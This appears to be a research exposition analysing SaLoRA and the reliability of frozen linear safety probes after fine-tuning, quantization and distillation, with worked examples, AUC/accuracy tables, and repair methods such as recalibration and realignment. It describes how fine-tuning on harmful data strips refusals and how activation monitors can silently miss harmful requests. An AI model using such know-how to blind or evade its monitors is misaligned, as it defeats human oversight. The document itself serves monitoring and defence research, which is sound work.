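SaLoRA is one of several defences that hold a model's representations in place during fine-tuning. It restricts where an adapter can write. Before training starts, the researcher runs harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model. Li and colleagues used 70% of AdvBench, which they put at around 300 prompts. For each weight matrix W that will get an adapter, this gives a set of inputs X_h and outputs WX_h. Singular value decomposition then finds the 32 perpendicular directions that account for most of those outputs. With these directions as the columns of U, the safety module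 is:

C = I − UUᵀ

Multiplying a vector by UUᵀ keeps only the part that lies in the 32 directions, and multiplying it by I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, keeps everything else. The adapted layer multiplies the adapter's output by C and then adds the result to the output of the frozen weights.

In two dimensions, suppose U is the single direction (1, 0). If the adapter produces (3, 4), the module removes the first coordinate and leaves (0, 4). If the frozen weights output (2, 0) on a harmful prompt, the layer's total output is (2, 4) with the module and (5, 4) without it. A frozen probe with weights (1, 0) would give (2, 4) the same score as the original output (2, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) would score it four points higher, because the module doesn't restrict the second coordinate.

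Li and colleagues arrived at this form by asking what would make the adapter's changes perpendicular to the original outputs on harmful text. Let D be the change in the adapter's output on that text. They wanted the dot products between CD and WX_h to be small, but D depends on training and no one can know it in advance. They therefore used the inequality

‖(CD)ᵀWX_h‖ ≤ ‖D‖ · ‖CᵀWX_h‖

and minimised the second factor, which contains only known quantities. (The bars here denote the largest singular value.) Setting C to zero would minimise it perfectly and disable the adapter, so they allowed C to remove only a fixed number of directions, and singular value decomposition finds the best choice.

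The projection makes training harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues therefore derived the starting values A₀ and B₀ from the original weights and the fine-tuning data, and subtracted CB₀A₀ from W so that the model at first behaves as before. For an input x, the adapted layer then outputs

Wx + C(BA − B₀A₀)x

Because C removes everything along U, the part of this output along U is the same as in the original model for any B and A, as long as x is unchanged. But an adapter in the first layer changes the second layer's input, and that change passes through the second layer's frozen weights, bypassing its safety module. In the two-dimensional example, the changed input might make the frozen weights output (1, 1) instead of (2, 0). Adding the adapter's filtered output, (0, 4), gives (1, 5). The first coordinate has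 dropped from 2 to 1, even though the module removed everything it should from the adapter's output.

How much this matters depends partly on where the adapters are. Li and colleagues report 16.8 million trainable parameters at rank 32. In a model the size of Llama-2-chat-7B, that count matches having adapters on two 4,096 × 4,096 attention matrices in each of the 32 layers and none on the MLPs. If so, the safety modules could change an MLP's output only by changing its inputs.

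The choice of U is also open to question. Li and colleagues calculated it only from harmful prompts and safe responses, without comparing them to benign text. The 32 directions are therefore the ones in which the outputs are largest, and they could equally reflect grammar, the chat format or the wording of refusals instead of what distinguishes harmful requests. *CSULoRA* (2026), which describes a related method, estimates safety directions from the difference between an aligned model and its base model, but cautions that even these may be entangled with learning unrelated to safety. According to Papernotes' *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, a summary of research on five open models, safety has no separate linear subspace that a projection could isolate. If so, a projection may still prevent damage, but by restricting changes to the model in general.

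### Harmful rates and probe accuracy with SaLoRA

After Alpaca training with SaLoRA, the harmful rate of Llama-2-chat-7B was 3.5% at rank 16 and 4.4% at rank 32. SaLoRA had the lower rate in all four models:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 / 32 | SaLoRA, rank 16 / 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% / 31.7% | 3.5% / 4.4% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% / 13.8% | 2.9% / 3.5% |
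| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% / 8.7% | 2.9% / 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% / 71.7% | 31.7% / 36.5% |

If around 300 prompts make up 70% of AdvBench, the test set has about 130, so the gap between 3.5% and 4.4% is about one response. For Llama-2-chat-7B, the gap between LoRA and SaLoRA is far too large to be explained by that kind of noise, but for Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B it is only about ten responses.

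SaLoRA also lowered the harmful rate on prompts from another source. The conference version by Li and colleagues adds a test of Llama-2-chat-7B on JailbreakBench, where the harmful rate was 37% with LoRA and 3% with SaLoRA. The rate was 4% to 5% when SaLoRA removed 16 directions instead of 32, and 1% to 2% when it removed 64. SaLoRA did not prevent the model from learning. After training on commonsense questions at rank 16, the model's average accuracy on eight tasks was 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA.

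Li and colleagues repeated the probing experiment on SaLoRA fine-tunes of Llama-2-chat-7B at ranks 16, 32 and 64. At every layer, the frozen probes were about as accurate on these models as on the original. They saw this as confirmation that SaLoRA preserves refusals by preserving the safety features.

The two results are consistent with the paper's explanation, since LoRA lowered both probe accuracy and refusal while SaLoRA largely preserved both. But SaLoRA limits how far the activations on harmful pairs can move, and a frozen probe's accuracy depends on how far they have moved, so the design would largely preserve probe accuracy even if the explanation were wrong. The same limit might preserve refusal in a different way, for example by keeping the adapter from changing how later layers respond to a harmful request. Separating these possibilities would require restoring only the features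 the probe uses.

Mistral's rate of unsafe answers to the harmful prompts fell from 47.8% before fine-tuning to 31.7% and 36.5% after it. Preservation alone doesn't explain this drop, since a method that only preserved the model's features should have left the rate about the same. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features and so made the safety features relatively stronger, but they did not probe Mistral to test this.

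SaLoRA gives much less protection when the training data contain harmful examples. In the separate test by *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, benign training with SaLoRA raised the Llama model's refusal rate to 99%, four points higher than with LoRA. When harmful questions with harmful answers made up 5% of the data, attacks succeeded 94% to 96% of the time after LoRA, and after SaLoRA they succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on a Qwen model. If frozen probes remained accurate on a model trained with SaLoRA on this harmful data, that would show that preserved features are not enough for refusal.

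### Other explanations for the fall in accuracy

The probes may have relied on the wording of the refusals in the harmful pairs. Alpaca consists largely of helpful answers, and training on it may change a model's activations when it reads a refusal. The frozen probes would then lose accuracy even if the model's representation of the requests hadn't changed. Probing the prompts alone would have ruled out this explanation, but Li and colleagues didn't do this.

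The frozen probe also lost more than ten points at the first layer, where activations seem to have moved but kept the distinction between refusals and ordinary replies. This layer reads the token vectors, which adapters on the attention matrices don't change, so its input was the same before and after fine-tuning. A rank-32 adapter can cancel at most 32 of a matrix's output dimensions, which would leave at least 4,064 of 4,096 in a matrix that started with all of them. Such a coarse distinction probably wouldn't disappear from all the remaining dimensions, so a retrained probe would very likely have recovered most of the loss. This argument doesn't extend to later layers, because their inputs had changed.

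Accuracy can also fall because the scores shift while their order stays the same. Something similar may have happened in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), where LoRA training on safety data seemed to move benign prompts towards the harmful side of a frozen probe. Li and colleagues reported only accuracy for Llama-2-chat-7B, but AUC would have shown whether the order stayed the same. Later studies have applied frozen probes to many more models and used more measures.

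Li and colleagues probed only one of their four models, and probably only after training on one dataset. A stronger test would compare probe accuracy in two versions of Llama-2-chat-7B they had already trained with LoRA, one on Alpaca and one on the commonsense questions. At rank 32, the commonsense version had a harmful rate of 5.8%, less than a fifth of the Alpaca version's rate. If changed features cause the loss of refusal, probe accuracy should have fallen much less in the commonsense version. If it fell equally in both, something else would account for most of the harmful responses.

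## How a frozen probe's accuracy can fall

Three changes in the activations could explain why frozen probes lost more than ten points of accuracy in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The activations for harmful and harmless prompts may shift together relative to the probe's threshold, the direction that separates the two groups may rotate, or the groups may merge. Only merging removes the distinction between them. A model can also stop refusing while the probe stays as accurate as before, if the activations stay the same but the model no longer uses them to refuse.

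### What changes the score

Let h be the original model's activation on a prompt and h′ the fine-tuned model's activation on the same prompt, with h′ = h + Δ. The change Δ can differ from prompt to prompt. A frozen probe keeps its weights w and offset b, so its new score is:

w·h′ + b = (w·h + b) + w·Δ

The last term is the length of w times the component of Δ along w, so it is zero for any movement perpendicular to w. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that affect no probe in a set. For one probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions. With 55 probes, as many as Shah and colleagues trained, it would have at least 4,041.

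Activations can therefore move a long way with little effect on a probe. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 25 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca moved Mistral-7B v0.1's average activation on benign prompts by about 29 units, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single activation entry. This movement had a cosine of only −0.001 with the probe's direction w, so it covered about 0.04 units along w. Training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, moved the average by 51 units at a cosine of 0.041, or about 2.1 units along w. The safety data moved the activations less than twice as far as Alpaca did overall, but more than fifty times as far along w, the direction that affects the score.

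### Separation, accuracy and AUC

To compare the cases, suppose a test has equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts. The probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1, 1), and its scores for harmful prompts follow N(+1, 1). The threshold is 0. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The threshold lies one standard deviation from each mean, so the probe classifies Φ(1) = 84.1% of each class correctly.

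The separation d′ is the distance between the two means divided by their common standard deviation σ:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / σ

Here d′ is 2. (The prime is part of the symbol's name and does not refer to fine-tuning.) Tsatsos derives the AUC from it. Take one random harmful score and subtract one random harmless score. The difference is also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of independent variables add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

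AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

In the example, this gives Φ(1.414) = 0.921. Inverting the formula gives d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC), which converts a measured AUC into a separation. Accuracy is highest here when the threshold is midway between the means, where it equals Φ(d′/2). If the scores are roughly normal with equal spreads, a measured AUC can therefore be used to estimate how accurate a frozen probe could be if only its threshold were moved.

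### A common shift

If fine-tuning adds about the same vector to every activation, all scores move by about the same amount. With a shift of one standard deviation towards the harmful side, the harmless scores follow N(0, 1) and the harmful scores N(2, 1). The probe now flags half of the harmless prompts and catches 97.7% of the harmful ones, so accuracy drops to 73.9%. With a shift of two standard deviations, it drops to 57.9%. The AUC stays at 0.921 in both cases, because adding the same number to every score does not change their order.

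A shift of the same size towards the harmless side lowers accuracy just as much, but the probe then misses half of the harmful prompts and flags only 2.3% of the harmless ones. The direction of the shift can't be determined from accuracy alone, and it matters if the model's refusals depend on something close to the probe's score. In that case, a shift towards the harmless side would make the model refuse less often, and a shift towards the harmful side would make it refuse more harmless requests.

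Moving the threshold by as much as the scores shifted fully restores accuracy. This recalibration doesn't change w and may need only harmless prompts, because the threshold can be set so that the probe flags the same share of them as before. *Operating-Point Failure* cites a test on constructed scores in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), where a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but less than half of that lost to a weaker signal.

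In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) saw signs of such a shift after harmful fine-tuning. The frozen probes had AUCs of 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 tests, but their accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of them. Recalibrating on benign prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so a shared shift can't explain all the losses.

Fine-tuning can also change the spread of the scores. In *Operating-Point Failure*, the new mean and spread of benign scores together accounted for the change in the share of benign prompts flagged, to within a factor of 1.5, in 90.5% of 63 tests, compared with 73.0% for the mean alone. If the spread in the worked example grows from 1 to 1.5 while the means stay the same, d′ falls to 1.33, accuracy to 74.8% and the AUC to 0.827. Moving the threshold wouldn't help, because it is already midway between the means.

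### A rotation

The safety direction runs from the mean activation of harmless prompts to the mean activation of harmful ones. Fine-tuning may turn it away from w without bringing the classes closer together. The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate if both classes are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

Let D be the distance between the two class means in the fine-tuned model, and θ the angle between its safety direction and w. Measured along w, the distance between the means is D cos θ. The spread along w is still σ, because a round cloud has the same width from every side. A retrained probe would, with enough data, point along the new safety direction and reach a separation of D/σ. Therefore:

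d′ (frozen) = d′ (retrained) × cos θ

After a rotation by θ, the frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the fine-tuned model. At 30° it keeps 87%, so d′ in the example falls from 2 to 1.73. If the threshold stays midway between the classes, accuracy is 80.7% and the AUC is 0.890. It would take a rotation of about 50° to lower accuracy by ten points, more than the 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured in a different set of models. A common shift of only about one standard deviation would lower accuracy by the same amount.

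Rotation may also leave the threshold no longer midway between the class means. Suppose activations have two dimensions, w is (1, 0), b is 0, and the class means are (−1, 5) for harmless prompts and (1, 5) for harmful ones. Rotating all activations by 30° about the origin changes the mean scores to −3.37 and −1.63. Nearly all harmful prompts now fall below the threshold and accuracy drops to 52.5%, although the AUC is 0.890, the same as when the threshold stays midway. The rotation shifted both classes' scores downward because the midpoint between the class means was far from the origin.

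Rotating the safety direction doesn't always lower the frozen probe's AUC. If the original class means differ by (2, 0) and fine-tuning changes this difference to (2, 1.15), the safety direction turns by 30°, but the frozen probe's separation is still 2 and its AUC is still 0.921. A retrained probe could also use the new component and reach 0.949. The frozen probe's separation is 87% of the retrained probe's, which agrees with the formula, but only because the retrained probe's separation is larger than the original.

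Real activations also vary more in some directions than in others, so the assumption of round clouds fails. Suppose the safety direction turns by 30° towards a direction in which both classes have a spread of 5 instead of 1. A retrained probe gains little from that noisy direction. Its separation is 1.74 and the frozen probe's is 1.73, so the frozen probe keeps 99% of the separation rather than the 87% expected from the angle. In the models that Tsatsos studied, which had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, above the predicted 82% to 86%.

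The angle is itself an estimate, and *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* warns that sampling noise alone makes two estimates of the same direction differ. Suppose the two classes form clouds whose means are 2 standard deviations apart, with equal variance in each of 100 dimensions. Two estimates of the safety direction in one unchanged model, each from a fresh set of 200 prompts per class, would typically have a cosine of about 0.8, or an angle of 37°. Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning reduces this problem because the two estimates then share much of their sampling error. Tsatsos did this, and correcting for noise changed his cosines by at most 0.03.

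A change of coordinates can even ruin a frozen probe without affecting the model's answers. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical output scores can differ in their last hidden layer only by an invertible affine map, meaning an invertible matrix followed by a shift. A probe f on the original activations then has a counterpart on the new ones, which undoes the map g before applying f:

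f′ = f ∘ g⁻¹

The counterpart gives every prompt its original score, but the frozen probe f may not. In the worked example, g could reverse the sign of the activation's component along w, and the final matrix could undo the reversal. The model's answers would not change, but the frozen probe's accuracy would fall to 15.9% and its AUC to 0.079. Fine-tuning is unlikely to make exactly this change, but the example shows that a frozen probe can fail even when the activations keep the information and the model still refuses as before.

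### A real merging of the classes

If the class means move closer together in every direction, any linear probe separates the classes less well. Suppose the distance between the means shrinks from 2 to 1.29 while the spread stays at 1 and the threshold stays midway between them. The frozen probe then has an accuracy of 74.0% and an AUC of 0.818. A 50° rotation gives the same accuracy and AUC, because it also reduces the separation along w to 1.29.

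Retraining the probe distinguishes the rotation from the merging. A retrained probe follows the rotated safety direction and regains an AUC of 0.921, but after the merging it reaches at most 0.818. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared frozen and retrained probes after several kinds of model update. Retraining recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that frozen probes had lost, so little of the typical loss came from merging.

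Shah and colleagues found that several directions can separate the same prompts, so partial merging is also possible. Suppose two perpendicular directions contribute equally to the original separation of 2, and fine-tuning removes the difference along one of them. The remaining separation is 1.41, and the safety direction has turned by 45°. The frozen probe keeps 71% of that separation, or 1, which gives an AUC of 0.760, while a retrained probe reaches 0.841. The rotation accounts for the gap between these two AUCs. The drop from the original 0.921 to 0.841 reflects information that linear probes can no longer recover, though a nonlinear classifier might still recover some of it.

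### A change in how the model uses the representation

When Δ is zero, the frozen probe gives every prompt the same score as before. Refusal can still disappear if fine-tuning changes only the layers after the probed one. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. Refusal of AdvBench requests fell from over 90% to at most 1%. The activations in the frozen layers stayed identical on every prompt, so a probe on any of those layers would have shown no change.

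A probe on a later layer might show a shift, rotation or merging that a probe on an earlier layer does not, so results from a single layer cannot establish that a model's representations survived as a whole. These changes can also occur alongside a change in how the model uses its representations. The probe's accuracy then falls for a reason that may have little to do with why the model stopped refusing.

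### Distinguishing the cases

The table applies the worked example to each case. The shift, rotation and merging are chosen to reduce the frozen probe's accuracy by about the same amount. "Recalibrated" means the frozen probe uses the best threshold for the new scores.

| Case | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUC | Recalibrated accuracy | Retrained-probe AUC | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
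| Original model | 84.1% | 0.921 | 84.1% | 0.921 | Intact |
| Common shift of one standard deviation | 73.9% | 0.921 | 84.1% | 0.921 | Depends on later layers |
| Rotation of 50° | 74.0% | 0.818 | 74.0% | 0.921 | Depends on later layers |
| Merging, distance 2 → 1.29 | 74.0% | 0.818 | 74.0% | 0.818 | Harder to limit to harmful requests |
| Change in use only | 84.1% | 0.921 | 84.1% | 0.921 | Weakened or lost |

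After a shift or rotation, how reliably the model refuses harmful requests depends on whether the later layers changed too. If they still respond to the old direction and threshold, they will misclassify prompts much as the frozen probe does. If fine-tuning adjusted them to the new activations, the model may refuse as reliably as before. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests have merged, a model that relies on this layer has less information for telling them apart, though it can still refuse everything or nothing.

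A common shift, a rotation and a merging can each lower frozen accuracy, so any of them could have caused the fall that Li and colleagues measured. The frozen probe's AUC would identify a pure shift, and a retrained probe would separate rotation from merging. None of these measurements can detect a change in how the model uses the feature, which requires a behavioural test.

Most real updates probably combine several cases, and the same measurements can be used to estimate how much each contributes. Suppose accuracy in the example falls from 84.1% to 70% and the frozen AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.890. An AUC of 0.890 corresponds to a separation of 1.73, which would give 80.7% accuracy with a well-placed threshold. Weaker separation along w therefore accounts for 3.4 of the 14.1 lost points, and the misplaced threshold for the other 10.7. If a retrained probe still reaches an AUC of 0.921, the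 classes are as far apart as before fine-tuning, and the 3.4 points were lost to rotation.

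## Frozen probes tested across many models and updates

Li and colleagues tested frozen probes on copies of a single model. Three studies in 2026 tested them on many more models and updates, with results that seem to conflict. Duan found that modest fine-tuning often lowers a frozen probe's AUC, while Tsatsos found almost no change in AUC after far heavier training. Lee and colleagues found that AUC mostly stayed high after harmful fine-tuning, but accuracy at the original threshold was often little better than guessing.

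### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan trained four kinds of probe on two aligned models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update to the models. One probe detected harmful requests, and another distinguished refusal from compliance. A third was trained to detect personal data in otherwise matching texts, and the fourth was trained on synthetic examples to detect high-stakes situations.

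Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen. The other seven were fine-tuning runs with LoRA or QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of quantized weights. The benchmark has 2,520 cells, each a test of one probe at one layer of one updated model. Quantization accounts for 840 of them.

| Update | Median change in AUC |
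|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 |
| LoRA | −0.037 |
| QLoRA | −0.057 |

Quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuned cells, depending on the method, and Duan judged about one in seven probes on fine-tuned models unusable. None of the 840 quantization cells failed that badly.

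The type of probe mattered as much as the update. Privacy probes lost at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cells, harmfulness probes in 35.9%, and refusal-compliance probes in only 7.9%. The low figure for refusal-compliance probes is surprising because some of the updates trained the model on refusals. An update can therefore change how often a model refuses without disturbing the direction that a refusal probe relies on.

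Across three random seeds for the adapter, Duan found that the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so a loss of 0.01 or 0.02 in a single fine-tuning run could be due to chance. Larger losses were partly predictable. Duan trained a predictor to rank cells by expected loss, using only information available before retesting the probe, such as its original AUC and the distance between the class means. For an unseen family of updates, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual one, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup of average losses. For an unseen language model, the gain over the lookup was negligible, which is unsurprising because the benchmark has only two models.

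### Realigning the activations

Retrained probes recovered nearly all of the AUC that Duan's frozen probes had lost, but retraining requires labelled prompts. Duan's cheaper repair needs only unlabelled prompts and access to both versions of the model. Each prompt gives a pair of activations, h from the original model and h′ from the updated one. The researcher fits a matrix A so that Ah′ comes close to h across the pairs, and then lets the frozen probe score Ah′ in place of h′:

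w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the updated activations, with the old weights converted to the new coordinates. Realignment therefore can't beat the best linear probe for the updated model or separate classes that have merged, but it can undo a rotation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a 30° rotation about the origin reduced accuracy to 52.5%. Here A would be a 30° rotation in the opposite direction, and accuracy would return to 84.1%.

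Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from three fine-tuning updates, with 54 cells for each type of probe. In 105 cells, the probe had lost too little to need repair, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Privacy probes needed repair in 51 cells, harmfulness probes in 27, high-stakes probes in 24 and refusal-compliance probes in 9.

The success rate was perfect partly because the criterion was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, so a harmfulness probe that started at 0.951 could pass at 0.71. The AUC values are better evidence of repair. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958.

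Duan fitted the map on prompts outside the test set. When the pairs were shuffled so that h and h′ came from different prompts, the map made the probes much worse, as did random rotations. The gain must therefore come from the correspondence between the two models' activations on the same prompt. As measured by a linear probe, the classes in these cells had moved but not merged.

### From base models to their successors

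Tsatsos asked whether a probe trained on a base model works on models that developers later made from it. He used four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors, the developer's own instruct model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

The table shows AUC on XSTest prompt groups held out from training. The last two columns give the share of the successor's class separation that the frozen probe kept, and the share expected if rotation were the only cause of loss and each class were spread equally in all directions. The expected share is cos θ.

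| Successor | Rotation | Probe on base model | Frozen probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Share kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% | 82% |
| Llama-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 88% | 82% |
| Qwen-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 95% | 86% |
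| Math-7B, instruct | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 91% | 83% |
| Llama-8B, instruct | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen-14B, instruct | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen-32B, instruct | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 99% | 96% |

The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. These estimates are imprecise because there were only eight groups of prompts, and the interval for the distilled Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045. The result doesn't depend on picking a favorable layer. Tsatsos repeated the test at every layer with a simpler classifier, which projects activations onto the safety direction, and the largest loss was 0.030. On 1,974 OR-Bench prompts that he never used for training, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053, from much lower starting values of 0.669 to 0.840.

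Some frozen probes did better on the successor model than on the model they were trained on. In Qwen-14B, converting AUCs to class separation with the formula for Gaussian scores gives about 2.34 for a probe trained on the instruct model and 1.80 for one trained on the base model. The frozen base-model probe achieved about 88% of the instruct model's separation, or about 2.06, which is still more than it achieved on the base model. Alignment training had made unsafe prompts easier to tell from safe ones, and this outweighed the loss from the probe's slightly wrong direction. A probe's AUC can therefore stay stable even when the probe no longer matches the model well.

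The cos θ prediction underestimated probe transfer for all four distilled models and erred in both directions for the instruct models. The uncertainty on each share is roughly 10 to 20 points, so the table supports the modest conclusion that the angle alone is a poor guide to how well a probe will transfer. The two largest rotations among the eight successors came with changes of only −0.003 and −0.011.

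The 30° rotation of the safety direction was part of a general change during distillation, rather than damage to the model's representation of safety in particular. Tsatsos checked this with 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, he split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way and took the direction from one set's mean to the other's. The other three used labels for whether a prompt starts with "How", whether any later word has a capital letter, and whether the prompt is longer than the median. In three of the distilled models, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group directions, and in the fourth it rotated slightly less than any of them. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

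Distillation barely changed the AUC with which the probes separated OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts from toxic ones, but it raised the false alarm rate at the old threshold of zero. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models.

### Harmful fine-tuning and the old threshold

Lee and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each of six aligned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two OLMo-2 models, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Afterwards the models refused almost nothing. For each model, they trained probes at four depths on the residual stream at the last token, using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. With three fine-tuning runs per model, there were 72 tests. AUC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995 in all of them, but accuracy was at most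 60% in 49 of them.

The probes were fitted and tested on the same 400 prompts, so the AUCs are probably too high. In a separate check on Llama with new prompts, the frozen probe's AUC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.958 to 0.973 for a cross-validated probe on the original Llama with different prompts. Harmful fine-tuning therefore probably reduced the probe's ability to rank prompts, but by far less than the accuracy figures suggest.

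Another of their tests suggests that the probes' scores fell. It used 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts, so a probe that labeled every prompt harmless would have an accuracy of 33%, and one that labeled every prompt harmful would have 67%. At the old threshold, the probes for several models had an accuracy of 33% or 34% at some depths. They still ranked harmful prompts above most benign ones, so nearly all scores had probably fallen below the threshold. A monitor built on these probes would have missed almost every harmful request at a time when the model had stopped refusing them.

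To test whether movement accounts for the lost accuracy, Lee and colleagues measured it in each of the 72 cells:

movement = |mean score after − mean score before| / standard deviation of the original scores

They then ranked the cells by how far the scores had moved and by accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.80, so accuracy was generally lower where the scores had moved further. Some such relation is unavoidable, because moving scores past a fixed threshold must eventually produce errors. The movement measure also can't distinguish a common shift from a merging of the classes, since the overall mean also moves if only the harmful prompts drop to the level of the harmless ones. In most cells, the movement combined with a high AUC points to a common shift.

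Resetting the threshold did not consistently repair the probes, so a common shift in scores does not fully explain their errors. Lee and colleagues used half of the benign prompts to set a new threshold, which 5% of those prompts exceeded, and tested it on the other half and the harmful prompts. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy reached 96% to 97% at layer 9 but only 63% to 70% at layer 24. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was 45% to 73% at layer 28, and some of these results were worse than with the old threshold. In Llama, the new threshold raised accuracy in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in four.

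Part of the problem is that the threshold is set to give 5% false alarms, not the highest accuracy. In the earlier worked example, harmless scores follow N(−1, 1) and harmful scores N(+1, 1). Allowing 5% false alarms puts the threshold at 0.645, where the probe catches only 63.9% of harmful prompts. Accuracy falls from 84.1% to 79.4%, although the model hasn't changed. This 4.7-point loss is within the range of 0.5 to 6.3 points that Lee and colleagues observed when they recalibrated a probe on a model they had fine-tuned on benign data. A wider spread of harmless scores increases the loss, because the threshold has to move further into the range of harmful scores to keep false alarms at 5%.

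On the new Llama prompts, recalibration raised the average of the two classes' accuracies from 60.2% to 71.3%, well short of full recovery. This partial recovery is consistent with a large shift common to both classes, combined with some loss of separation between them along the probe's direction.

### Probes based on anchor prompts

A probe might survive updates better if it didn't use raw activations at all. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by its relation to a fixed list of other prompts, called anchors. For activations u and v, the angle between them is:

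s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

With 300 anchors, a prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, and the researchers train a logistic regression on those angles. A "local" anchored probe computes the angles at one layer. A "global" one first joins the activations from several layers into one long vector, so it computes only one angle per anchor.

The method is mainly meant to move probes between separately trained models, whose activations do not share coordinates. Ordinary probes transferred from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though both models have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. An ordinary frozen probe works on a fine-tuned model only because that model keeps most of the original model's coordinates.

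Bakker and Louizos also tested frozen probes after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, with 256 or 512 examples based on the safety dataset BeaverTails. The probes had to separate unsafe from safe XSTest prompts. Changes in AUC are in hundredths, and each range covers the two dataset sizes:

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Local anchored | Global anchored |
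|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −8.0 to −9.7 | −4.0 to −6.8 | −3.3 to −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −9.3 to −9.8 | −7.1 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −5.1 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −4.8 to −5.8 | −6.7 to −7.5 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

The global probes lost the least in every setting. The experiment compared the updated model's activations with anchors recorded in the original model. Only the prompt activations had rotated, so their angles to the anchors could change. The result therefore can't be explained by angles staying the same when all activations rotate together. When Bakker and Louizos recorded the anchors again in the updated model, the global probes did about equally well or worse.

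Combining layers may matter more than using anchors. On the 7B model, the local probes, which used anchors at one layer, lost more than ordinary probes in all four settings. The global probes combined six layers and lost almost nothing. An ordinary probe on the same six layers joined together would help test this, but that comparison is missing. The global probes also started with an AUC above 0.99, so the scores of many prompts could shift somewhat before their ranking changed.

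### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when accuracy and AUC are considered separately. Tsatsos found that thresholds failed while the ranking of prompts largely held, as did Lee and colleagues. The ten-point fall in accuracy that Li and colleagues saw is small compared with some of the losses after harmful fine-tuning. If scores are Gaussian with equal spread, Duan's original harmfulness AUC of 0.951 corresponds to a best accuracy of 87.9%. Losing 0.037, the median under LoRA, would reduce this to 83.3%. With the threshold still optimally placed, a ten-point loss would require AUC to fall to about 0.86, a drop more than twice as large as that median. Such drops occur, but a modest loss of separation combined with a shifted threshold could explain the result without so large a drop.

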